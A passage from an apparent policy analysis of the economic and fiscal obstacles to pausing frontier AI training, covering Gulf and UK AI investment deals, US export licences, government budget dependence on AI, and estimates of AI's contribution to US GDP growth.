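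Saudi Arabia made a similar pledge in May 2025, when Trump announced that it would invest $600 billion in the United States (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025). In November, when the two governments signed further agreements on AI and defence, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said he would raise the total to almost $1 trillion. That is about as much as the country's sovereign wealth fund held at the end of 2024, and the fund has expensive projects to pay for at home. An earlier Saudi pledge is also a reason for doubt. In 2017 the White House announced $110 billion of arms sales to the kingdom, but by autumn 2018 the Saudis had signed for only about $14.5 billion.

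The Saudi counterpart to G42 is Humain, a state-backed AI company founded in May 2025. According to the newsletter article *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals*, its first announcements included a $10 billion joint investment with the chipmaker AMD and a $5 billion "AI Zone" with Amazon. Nvidia was to supply 18,000 GB300 chips first, then several hundred thousand more processors over five years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number as for G42, which covered the first Nvidia shipment but only a small part of the five-year plan. The licence-free treatment of July 2026 applies only to the UAE, so Humain remains more exposed than G42 to a change in US policy.

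Britain's version is the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Trump and Starmer signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It is a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it commits neither government to spend anything. The investment pledges came from American technology firms, which announced £31 billion for Britain to coincide with the visit. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of that, but only about half was capital spending, and the rest was the cost of running its British operations.

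Three months later Washington suspended the deal, partly because of objections to Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The companies could continue with their plans, which did not legally depend on the memorandum. But the Trump administration was willing to hold up cooperation on AI for an advantage in an ordinary trade dispute. This fits poorly with the idea that governments treat such deals as untouchable, although suspending a memorandum has few consequences.

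### What each side expects

Gulf governments want an income that will outlast oil. They have cheap energy, land and capital, which they can sell abroad in the form of computing power. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the UAE could export AI services (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. The UAE also gets better AI for its own government, hospitals and schools.

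The American government expects chip sales and inward investment, and it wants its allies to build on American technology before China can offer them an alternative. The Middle East Institute calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). As part of the bargain, Reuters reported, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. (In China itself, the administration has allowed some chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.)

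The chip sales are small relative to the American economy. If Narayan's figure of 70% to 75% for the chips' share of a data centre's value holds in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia and other suppliers would earn about $27 billion from the first gigawatt. Spread over two years, that is less than 0.05% of American GDP a year. Losing the sales would be a setback for Nvidia but would be too small to notice in national growth figures.

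The UAE has more at stake relative to its size, but mostly in the future. The first gigawatt costs about 7% of one year's Emirati output, and most of the money goes abroad to pay for equipment. A halt to construction would therefore save the UAE a large import bill, but the country would lose the chance to sell AI services later. It has already faced some delay, since the war has sent part of the campus back to the planning stage.

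### Which terms a training limit would break

A limit on training frontier models would leave most of the published terms intact. The UAE could still receive chips, American companies could still operate them, and both sides could still screen customers and exclude China. None of the terms requires models to keep improving. The partners also planned the site largely for inference. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* lists "low-latency inferencing", or answering users in the region quickly, among the site's aims. Under a training limit, OpenAI could use the finished buildings to serve its existing models to customers across the Gulf, India and East Africa.

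The other 4.8 gigawatts are less secure. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Such companies would need less capacity if they couldn't train larger models, and they might also worry about customers losing interest in models that had stopped improving. But demand for inference may keep growing for years as more businesses adopt existing models. The campus would probably shrink under a long training limit, but the companies haven't published how they planned to divide it between training and inference.

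Under the matching promise, a smaller campus would also reduce what the UAE owes. If G42 stopped at 1 gigawatt, the UAE would have to pay for 1 gigawatt in the United States instead of 5. The US government would lose investment it had hoped for without the UAE breaking its promise.

A data-centre moratorium would do far more damage. Sanders' bill would undo both halves of the bargain, because it would block the American sites that the UAE has promised to finance and its export ban would cut off the UAE's chips unless the UAE passed comparable laws. A global pause that capped the number of chips would have a similar effect, even if it left every existing model running.

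### Who could demand compensation

If a training limit reduced the value of the site, the first dispute would be between companies. G42 has paid for buildings expecting OpenAI to use them. Commercial contracts often excuse a party when a new law makes performance illegal, but a training limit would not make it illegal to run a data centre. OpenAI would probably still have to pay for the capacity it had reserved, unless its contract covered this situation. Under an export ban, by contrast, Nvidia could plead that the government had forbidden delivery, and G42 would be left with empty buildings.

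Investors would find it hard to sue the US government over a pause. The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Britain under which investors could take it to international arbitration. Owners of American data centres could argue that a pause had taken their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids, but courts rarely accept this argument when a regulation leaves property with some profitable use. Holders of export licences would have an even weaker case. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a gun importer after the government withdrew its import permits, because its lost sales had depended entirely on those permits.

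The governments themselves have mostly political remedies. The White House's summary of the UAE agreement mentions no penalty for either side. The UAE could retaliate by withholding investment, buying Chinese chips or helping the American military less. These threats have some influence in Washington, especially after the war, but they probably wouldn't sway a president who thought frontier training was about to cause a catastrophe.

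### Export licences as a means of restraint

The same arrangements also give the US government more control over AI in the Gulf than it has over most foreign industries. It decides which companies may receive chips, can require them to report on their security, and has set a date by which G42 must become a US company or apply again. It can also act quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public. The July 2026 rule took effect the day the department issued it.

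In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its control from the sale of chips to their use. A new rule requires a licence for data centres anywhere that want to give Chinese companies "significant" amounts of computing power from advanced American chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department also imposed licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that they would be diverted. Several of these countries have courted data-centre investment, as the UAE has. The Trump administration was evidently willing to hinder their plans, and to reduce American chipmakers' sales somewhat, for the sake of security.

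A government that can ask who is using a cluster could also ask what they are training on it. The Abu Dhabi site already has a known location, a short list of operators and checks on customers, all of which would suit the monitored data centres in Barnett's design. The United States could make future chip deliveries conditional on keeping training runs below a threshold. The UAE would have a strong reason to agree, because it has spent billions on buildings that are worth little without the chips.

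This has limits. An export licence mainly controls new chips, and refusing one does not switch off those already installed. In Abu Dhabi, the US government could give orders to OpenAI and Oracle because they are American companies, but it has less control over sites that local companies run. If the UAE turned to Chinese suppliers, the US would also need China's cooperation. The November rule was also easier to adopt than a training limit would be. It fell mainly on Chinese users and foreign data centres, and the department exempted many American companies from the new country restrictions, whereas a training limit would fall on those companies first.

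The war may have made monitoring harder too. Epoch AI follows the construction of Stargate UAE partly through satellite images, which work well for a large campus in a flat desert but would work much less well for smaller data centres underground or inside mountains. To verify a pause there, a government would need on-site inspectors or trustworthy reports from the operators, and both would be easier to obtain before the next chip deliveries than after.

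## Tax receipts, debt forecasts and public stakes in AI

A government's budget can also come to depend on AI. The government may be counting on AI to make the economy grow fast enough to contain its debt, or it may already collect a large share of its taxes from AI companies and their employees. A pause could threaten both the growth and the tax receipts. The growth may never arrive even without a pause, but the receipts already pay for schools and roads.

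### Bessent's case for 3% growth

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that AI could help the economy grow quickly without inflation. In a June 2026 interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), he said he was open to the idea that the AI boom could raise productivity and bring inflation back down to the Federal Reserve's target. If workers produce more per hour, companies can pay them more without raising prices, and the central bank has less reason to raise interest rates. Bessent compared this with the 1990s, when Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan judged that computers and the internet would allow such growth and mostly held off raising rates.

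One encouraging part of the comparison is that federal debt held by the public fell from almost half of GDP in 1993 to about a third in 2001. But Congress had also raised taxes and restrained spending, and part of the revenue came from a stock-market boom that then collapsed.

Bessent wants growth of 3% a year and a deficit of 3% of GDP. In August 2026, just after the gross national debt passed $40 trillion, he told reporters outside the White House, "We're gonna have to grow our way out of this" (transcript in Roll Call, *Press Briefing*, 2026). He did not mention AI in that exchange. He talked about a growth strategy for the G20 and said that he and the budget director were looking at ways to reduce the deficit. In a television interview the same day, he put his hopes in new factories and the tax write-offs that encourage companies to build them (Lichtenberg, *Scott Bessent on the national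 debt*, 2026). AI is therefore one of several sources of growth in Bessent's argument, and his remark about the debt is weak evidence that he is relying on AI in particular.

Trump was even more confident. "The way you take care of debt is with growth," he said the next day (Pringle, 2026, *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt*). Kent Smetters, who runs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a tool for analysing fiscal policy, told Pringle that the plan was "pretty clearly" not feasible. He thinks a government has to deal with its debt first to help growth.

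### The White House and the Congressional Budget Office

The White House (2026) budget assumes growth of 3.5% in 2026 and an average of 3.0% a year through 2036. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares forecasts for Congress, expects 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% a year after that. The forecasts differ partly because CBO has to assume that current laws stay in place, while the White House assumes that Congress and the agencies will carry out the president's policies.

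The White House names deregulation, abundant energy and reindustrialisation as examples of those policies, but doesn't say how much of the growth it expects to come from AI. A Washington Examiner commentary, *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), inferred that AI was a significant part of the calculation. That is plausible, but the budget has no breakdown to confirm it.

CBO forecast in February that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this would make output 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

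Growth in 2026 has been closer to CBO's forecast. The economy grew at a 2.2% rate in the second quarter, and even optimistic Wall Street forecasters expected only 2.5% for the year (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had forecast 5% for 2027. The economist Menzie Chinn compared the forecasts in August and found that GDP was following the average private forecast (Chinn, 2026, *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*). Sustained growth of 3% would also be unusual. The US economy has grown that fast in only five calendar years since 2000 (Steil and Schuster, 2026, *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*).

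The president's budget contained no totals for the deficit or the debt (CBO, 2026), so outside analysts had to work them out from other tables. In the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, debt falls to 94% of GDP by 2036. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the same budget leads to 121% under CBO's assumptions, and attributes most of the gap between the two sets of projections to their economic forecasts. The White House updated its forecasts over the summer, but Capretta (2026), in *The Office of Management and Budget’s Minimalist Mid-Session Review*, found little useful information in the update about the state of the public finances. The administration's debt plans therefore depend heavily on fast growth, but it has not published a figure for how much AI is supposed to contribute.

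### Debt after ten years

A short calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Economists measure debt as a share of GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. The share changes each year as follows:

*Next year's debt share = this year's share × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit*

The growth rate here includes inflation. The primary deficit is the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Interest and the primary deficit add to the debt, while growth makes it smaller relative to the economy.

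CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts debt held by the public at 100.6% of GDP in 2026. If real growth is 1.8%, inflation is 2.1%, the average interest rate is 3.8% and the primary deficit is 2.1% of GDP, debt reaches 120% of GDP in 2036, which matches CBO's projection. The table shows the result if growth is 3% instead.

| Real growth | Other assumptions | Debt in 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
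| 1.8% | As above | 120% |
| 3% | Spending grows as fast as the economy | 108% |
| 3% | Spending stays at the dollar amounts planned under slow growth | 96% |
| 3% | Spending grows as fast as the economy; interest rate one point higher | 118% |

Faster growth raises tax revenue. In the second row, the government spends the extra revenue, and debt still rises. In the third, it uses all of the extra revenue to borrow less, and debt falls slightly. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, expects some of the gain to disappear without any decision by Congress. At a conference in October, he pointed out that growth raises wages, and higher wages raise Social Security benefits. A strong economy also tends to raise interest rates.

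These assumptions can explain much of the disagreement about how fast the economy needs to grow. Bessent says 3% is enough. Steil and Schuster agree that debt roughly stabilises at that rate, but they doubt the country can sustain such growth. The necessary rate is 3.5% to 4% in the Penn Wharton model, and Swagel's rough estimate was 5% to 6%. In the formula, if spending keeps pace with the economy, debt stops rising at growth of just under 4%. With the interest rates Swagel assumed, 4% to 5%, the formula gives a necessary growth rate of about 4% to 5%, which reaches only the bottom of his estimate.

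The same method gives a rough estimate of how much a pause could change CBO's forecast. If AI contributed nothing, growth would be 1.7% instead of 1.8%, and debt in 2036 would be about 122% of GDP instead of 120%. CBO's current forecast therefore shows a poor debt outlook that AI improves only slightly. A pause on training would have a smaller effect than removing AI's whole contribution, because companies could keep adopting existing models.

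If AI is the reason for the White House's 3% growth forecast, the stakes are much higher, because losing AI's contribution could add more than 20 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP by 2036. CBO may also raise its growth forecast partway toward the White House's. Swagel said that the agency had detected faster growth in total factor productivity and that its next forecast, due early in 2027, would include its views on AI and show stronger growth, though he did not expect this to be enough to fix the deficit. If CBO raised AI's contribution to half a percentage point a year, debt equal to about ten percent of GDP would depend on it.

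AI investment also affects what the government pays to borrow. Long-term interest rates reached a 24-year high in 2026. Ma lists heavy borrowing by the hyperscalers (the companies that build the largest data centres) among the causes, along with oil prices, inflation and the size of the public debt. The White House estimates that interest rates one percentage point higher than forecast would add $3.8 trillion to deficits by 2036, while growth one point lower would add $4.3 trillion. A pause that reduced companies' borrowing might therefore save the Treasury some interest. But it could also raise the government's interest costs if investors had been lending because they expected AI to make the debt affordable.

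Steil and Schuster suggest ways to stabilise the debt without relying on growth, including a new value-added tax and slower growth in Social Security benefits for high earners. Together, their measures could cut deficits by about $250 billion a year, or about 0.8% of GDP, considerably more than AI contributes in CBO's forecast. They imply that these measures would be unpopular in Washington. A president who expects growth to solve the problem can avoid proposing them, but a pause would make that harder.

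### Britain's official forecast

Britain's independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), rather than ministers, makes the growth forecast that the government's borrowing rules rely on. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, with only a modest allowance for AI. The new forecast covers growth from all causes, but it is lower than the 1.5 percentage points that the government had said AI alone might add.

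The cut lowered expected tax receipts in 2029–30 by about £16 billion, or roughly £5 billion for each tenth of a point. At that rate, adding 0.4 points, the bottom of the OECD's range for AI, would raise receipts by more than £20 billion, about as much as the government's margin for meeting its main borrowing rule. Because the OBR hasn't added this to its forecast, a pause would mainly deprive the Treasury of a possible future gain.

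Britain is more immediately exposed through share prices. In the same report, the OBR modelled a fall of about a third in British and foreign shares. Borrowing rose in that scenario, partly because people paid less tax on capital gains and other wealth and partly because the economy weakened. American technology companies account for much of the world stock market, so a pause in the United States could affect British tax receipts even if Britain's own AI plans continued.

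### Taxes that governments already collect

California depends on technology shares more directly. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and it taxes employees on the company shares they receive as pay. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, attributed much of the recent strength in income-tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI. The office still forecast a deficit of almost $18 billion for the next budget, because the state constitution reserves much of any extra revenue for schools and savings. In January Governor Gavin Newsom forecast a deficit of only about $3 billion, largely because he did not allow for a fall in the stock market, as the office had.

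California has regulated frontier AI despite this dependence. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. But complying with SB 53 costs the companies very little, so we can't infer from it whether California would accept a measure that lowered their share prices.

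Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, raises money from them by taxing the computers inside. Data centres provide nearly half of the county's property-tax revenue, around $900 million a year, which has let it keep taxes on homes down.

Loudoun County would still collect revenue if companies stopped training new models, because it taxes computers whatever they run, and many of its data centres do ordinary cloud computing. But a server's taxable value falls quickly, from half its purchase price in the first year to a tenth by the fifth. At the 2025 rate of $4.15 per $100 of value, $100 million of new servers would bring in about $2.1 million in the first year and about $400,000 in the fifth. The county's income would therefore stay steady only if companies kept replacing their machines. They would probably do so under a pause on training if customers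 still wanted to use existing models. A moratorium like Senator Sanders', which would also ban upgrades, would reduce the county's income within a few years.

South Korea's tax revenue from AI depends on data centres in other countries. The memory chip maker SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won (roughly $33 billion) in 2025. A 24% tax on that profit, before credits and deductions, would raise about 11 trillion won, nearly a fifth of all the corporate tax the government collected in 2024.

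South Korea also lost some of this income recently. When memory prices slumped in 2023, Samsung made a loss at home and paid no corporate tax there the following year. The government's corporate-tax receipts fell 40%, from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion in 2024, although a cut in the tax rate and weak profits in other industries contributed. The government coped by drawing on public funds and not spending some of the money it had budgeted, which was painful but affordable. But the market caused that slump, and voters might be less forgiving if a government deliberately caused the next one.

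### What the tax breaks cost

Governments also give up revenue to encourage data centres. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. Congress's tax staff estimated that this would cost $363 billion over ten years across all industries. CBO expected corporate tax receipts to fall from $452 billion in 2025 to $404 billion in 2026.

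A profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips and deducts the whole cost at once reduces its tax bill that year by $2.1 billion, at the 21% federal rate. Under the ordinary schedule for computers, it would deduct a fifth of the cost in the first year and save $420 million. The company owes the difference of about $1.7 billion in later years, when it has no deductions left for those chips. But it can keep postponing tax for as long as its chip spending grows, because each year's new deductions exceed the ones it has used up.

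According to Lichtenberg, Bessent accepts that the write-offs reduce revenue today but calls them "an investment in the future" that will increase the tax base. If he is right, the federal government is giving up revenue now to collect more later. A pause would at first raise corporate tax receipts from companies with healthy profits from advertising, online shopping or existing AI models, because they would lose the large deductions when they stopped buying chips. Lower capital gains and any job losses would reduce other tax receipts, which could easily outweigh this increase.

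About three dozen states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In Texas, according to the watchdog group Good Jobs First, the official cost estimate for 2025 rose from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Auditors for Virginia's legislature found that the state's exemption saved companies $928 million in state and local tax in fiscal 2023. Taxpayers across Virginia are giving up revenue partly so that companies will build in Loudoun County, which then collects the property tax.

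Virginia loses the full $928 million only if the companies would have made the same investments there without the exemption. In an earlier study, the auditors estimated that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere. If so, Virginia could not have collected most of that sales tax. But most of that investment would have gone to other states, so the country would have gained little from Virginia's offer. A national pause would affect every state at once, so it would not create the same fear of losing business to a neighbour.

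### Chip sales to China and shares in Intel

The Trump administration has also sought a direct share of the industry's income. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25%. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips entering the United States, which covers those that pass through on their way from Taiwan to China.

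The money is probably too small to influence a decision as big as an AI pause. If Nvidia sold $20 billion of these chips to China in a year, the government would collect $5 billion, less than 0.1% of the $5.6 trillion in revenue that CBO (2026) projects for 2026. But the government now makes money from sales that its own officials must review for risks to national security.

Also in August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had promised the company. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gains if Intel grows but has little say in how the company does so. Even a controlling stake would have given it little power over frontier training, since Intel makes chips and has no frontier model.

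### Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the government 50% of large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The same week, Trump spoke warmly about a milder version. Officials had discussed with AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, whether companies might voluntarily hand over some shares and whether the returns might go to American households. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

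Trump said Americans would benefit from AI's success and so "they're going to like it better". This is the main reason to expect public ownership to make a pause harder. A fall in the value of AI companies now mostly hurts shareholders, but if every household received a yearly payment from those companies, every household would have something to lose. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil money, and cutting it is politically dangerous. Governor Bill Walker halved the payment in 2016, and two years later the state elected a successor who had promised to restore it in full.

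Sanders wrote that the fund would grow if the companies kept growing as fast as many analysts expect, which would give the government a shareholder's interest in fast development. But he also wants the public's shares to let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans. A government with half the votes at each leading company could oppose a dangerous training run without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and its directors would see internal safety reports that regulators might never receive. It could also slow all the companies together more easily than they could themselves.

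The power the stake would provide depends on its terms. Half of the shares may not carry half of the votes, because founders of technology companies often keep a special class of shares with extra votes. A company that donates shares could choose non-voting ones, which would give the public a financial interest but no control. A compulsory transfer could include votes, but the companies would probably challenge it in court as a taking of private property without compensation. A stake in American companies would also not give the government a vote in Chinese ones.

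The government could also reduce its financial interest in AI by selling the shares and investing in a broad range of companies. Alaska's dividend now depends more on its fund's worldwide investments than on how much oil the state pumps. An AI fund that did the same could keep paying households during a pause if the rest of the market held up. But the public would lose the votes that Sanders wants, since it would have a say over AI development through the shares only while its money remained at risk in AI.

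Sacks opposed the Sanders bill, though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public about job losses. He objected that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" he already saw under way. A government that owned the leading AI companies could use their models to watch citizens, shape what they read and punish dissent. This worry applies to a slowdown too, because officials with the power to stop a training run could use that power to favour a political ally or force changes to a model's answers.

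Even with full voting rights, a government might not use its stake to slow an AI company down. Norway's government owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and supports international climate agreements, yet it has kept the company producing oil and gas. The Trump administration, which wants AI companies to build faster, could use its votes to press a cautious company to speed up.

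## How much economic growth comes from AI investment

Published estimates of how much American growth comes from AI investment range from about an eighth to nearly all of it, and Sacks's 75% is near the top. The estimates differ mostly because economists count different kinds of spending over different months, and only some of them subtract imported equipment. Those who do usually arrive at about a third or less. Even these lower estimates don't measure how much growth the country would lose without AI.

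### How economists calculate a contribution

A category of spending contributes more to growth the larger it is and the faster it rises. For a single quarter, its contribution in percentage points is roughly:

*Contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth during the quarter × 4*

Multiplying by 4 turns a quarterly change into an annual rate, which is how the United States reports its growth. In early 2025, for example, information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP, and companies increased their spending on them by 8% in one quarter. Multiplying 4% by 8% and then by 4 gives about 1.3 percentage points of growth. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by three Federal Reserve economists, uses this formula with a small correction for compounding.

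GDP measures production, but statisticians calculate it by adding up what households, companies and governments spend. Some of that money buys foreign goods, so they subtract imports. If a company installs a $3 million rack of servers from Mexico, investment rises by $3 million, imports rise by $3 million, and American GDP stays the same. An economist who counts the investment but ignores the import is counting foreign production as American.

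The national accounts also have no line for AI. They sort investment by what a company buys, so a server that trains a frontier model falls into the same category as one that runs a payroll. Economists have to choose the categories that seem closest:

- "Computers and peripheral equipment" includes the servers in data centres, but also ordinary office computers.
- "Information processing equipment" is broader and takes in medical instruments and photocopiers.
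- Software is a much larger category than computers, and most of it existed before the AI boom.
- Research and development includes the cost of training a model, but also the cost of developing a drug.
- Data-centre construction is closely tied to AI, but the buildings cost much less than the computers inside them.

The companies' own accounts don't solve the problem. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses.

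Epoch AI tries to separate AI from ordinary computing by projecting how computer spending would have changed as a share of GDP if the 2015 to 2022 trend had continued. It attributes spending above that projection to AI, then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment. This method would underestimate AI spending if companies had cut back on office computers to pay for AI, because those cuts would hide some of the increase.

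Epoch AI's result is a share of GDP, so it is more useful than a share of growth for judging a complete stop. If companies stopped spending on AI, the economy would lose all of that spending rather than just its yearly increase, minus the part that went on imports. The investment firm Apollo expected the hyperscalers to spend about $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). A complete stop could therefore reduce growth for a year by more than AI currently adds to it.

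### From 92% to 28% in the first half of 2025

The best-known high estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He calculated that without investment in information processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that these categories made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth.

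Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, later subtracted the imports in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They found that technology investment contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.6 in the second. In the data they used, growth in those quarters was −0.6% and 3.8%. On average, technology investment therefore contributed about 0.45 points of the 1.6% growth, or 28%. Furman's 92% figure covers the same six months and nearly the same categories.

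The 28% is probably a little low, because some of the imports that Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted may have been equipment that didn't count as investment until later quarters. Imports of computers rose at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025, as companies hurried to bring in goods before new tariffs. A server counts as an import when it enters the country, but it doesn't count as investment in equipment until a company buys it for use.

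They put the average share for the first nine months of 2025 at about 20%, and found that consumer spending contributed more than technology in every quarter. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics gave Edwards an even lower figure for the same period, 0.3 of 2.5 percentage points, or 12%. Patro and Rubinton (2026) concluded in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a tracker from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that AI-related investment had contributed significantly to growth over those months. Their broad set of categories included research and development, software, information processing and data centres.

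To avoid the import problem, Carpinelli and colleagues also added up the output of American technology industries, including electronics manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. That figure includes a lot of ordinary computing, but it also includes sales of AI services, which the investment figures leave out.

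Renting out AI chips could become as important to GDP as construction. By one estimate, a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If customers use it fully, it pays for itself in about a year. A pause on training would stop AI companies from renting chips to build new models, spending that counts as research and development. Rents would probably fall too, because chips now used for training would become available for inference.

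### The first quarter of 2026

Bove got 76%, close to Sacks's 75%, by adding up the contributions of information processing equipment, software, and research and development. Together they accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2.0% growth.

The Federal Reserve economists counted software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their result as 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points of growth, or 35%. Subtracting imports lowered the contribution by 0.45 points, from 1.18 to 0.73. These numbers show where the gap between 76% and 35% comes from.

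| Measure for the first quarter of 2026 | Contribution (points) | GDP growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment, software, and research and development | 1.52 | 2.0% | 76% |
| The same spending, with updated GDP growth | 1.52 | 2.1% | 72% |
| Federal Reserve economists' categories, before imports | 1.18 | 2.1% | 56% |
| Federal Reserve economists' categories, after imports | 0.73 | 2.1% | 35% |

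Imports account for 21 percentage points of the 41-point gap, the choice of categories for about 16, and the update to GDP growth for about 4. The estimate for categories is approximate because the government had also updated some of the investment figures by then.

Sacks's 75% was therefore a reasonable figure for total spending on technology, but he mistakenly treated it as the share of American growth that came from AI. About half of it was foreign output or spending in categories that the Federal Reserve economists thought too loosely connected to AI.

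The 35% isn't exact either, because the import adjustment is rough. Some imported computers are laptops for households, which count as consumption and not investment. To allow for this, Soto and colleagues scale down computer imports by the share of capital goods in a total that covers capital and consumer goods:

*Weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)*

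But this total includes imported clothes and toys, and households buy very few servers, so the weight probably makes the subtraction too small. Computer hardware also makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to research cited by Axios. The rest includes cooling systems and electrical equipment, some of which goes into the data centres and power facilities that the Federal Reserve economists count in full.

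Another error works in the opposite direction. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, so the price of an imported chip includes a large American profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the national accounts may leave out some of this income if companies don't record it as an export of services. In that case, subtracting the chip's full price as an import also subtracts some American output.

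### Why the share jumps from quarter to quarter

The Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, reports in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) that the whole economy grew at only 0.5%. AI therefore made up 150% of growth before subtracting imports, or 28% after. The first figure can exceed 100% because other parts of the economy shrank. A high share of growth can therefore reflect either a boom in AI or weakness in the rest of the economy.

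Revisions also change AI's share of growth. Econbrowser's blog post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reported an earlier version of the Federal Reserve estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in which AI contributed 0.63 points of 1.6% growth, or 39%. In September BEA raised growth for that quarter again, to 2.5%. If AI's contribution stayed at 0.73 points, its share fell to 29% even though companies had spent the same amount on AI.

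Comparing whole years avoids some of this noise. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, of the bank ING, looked at growth between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Information processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50% of it. Counting only computers and software lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting imports lowered it further to 36%. Knightley suspected that some of this was ordinary technology spending, and put AI's share at "around a third". This is the most useful single figure for 2026 so far, because it subtracts imports and doesn't depend on one unusual quarter.

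Other economists still publish higher estimates. In November, Torsten Slok of Apollo estimated that AI investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His estimate is close to the Federal Reserve economists' first-quarter figure before they subtracted imports.

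The latest data are for the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 4.3%, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

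But imports rose just as much. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and semiconductors. On this measure, AI investment added almost nothing to growth in one of the strongest quarters in years. Analysts at the Russian firm Eyler estimated that AI-related imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US GDP growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). They linked the surge in imports to a 15% tariff, due to start on 4 December, on polysilicon products such as the wafers used to make chips.

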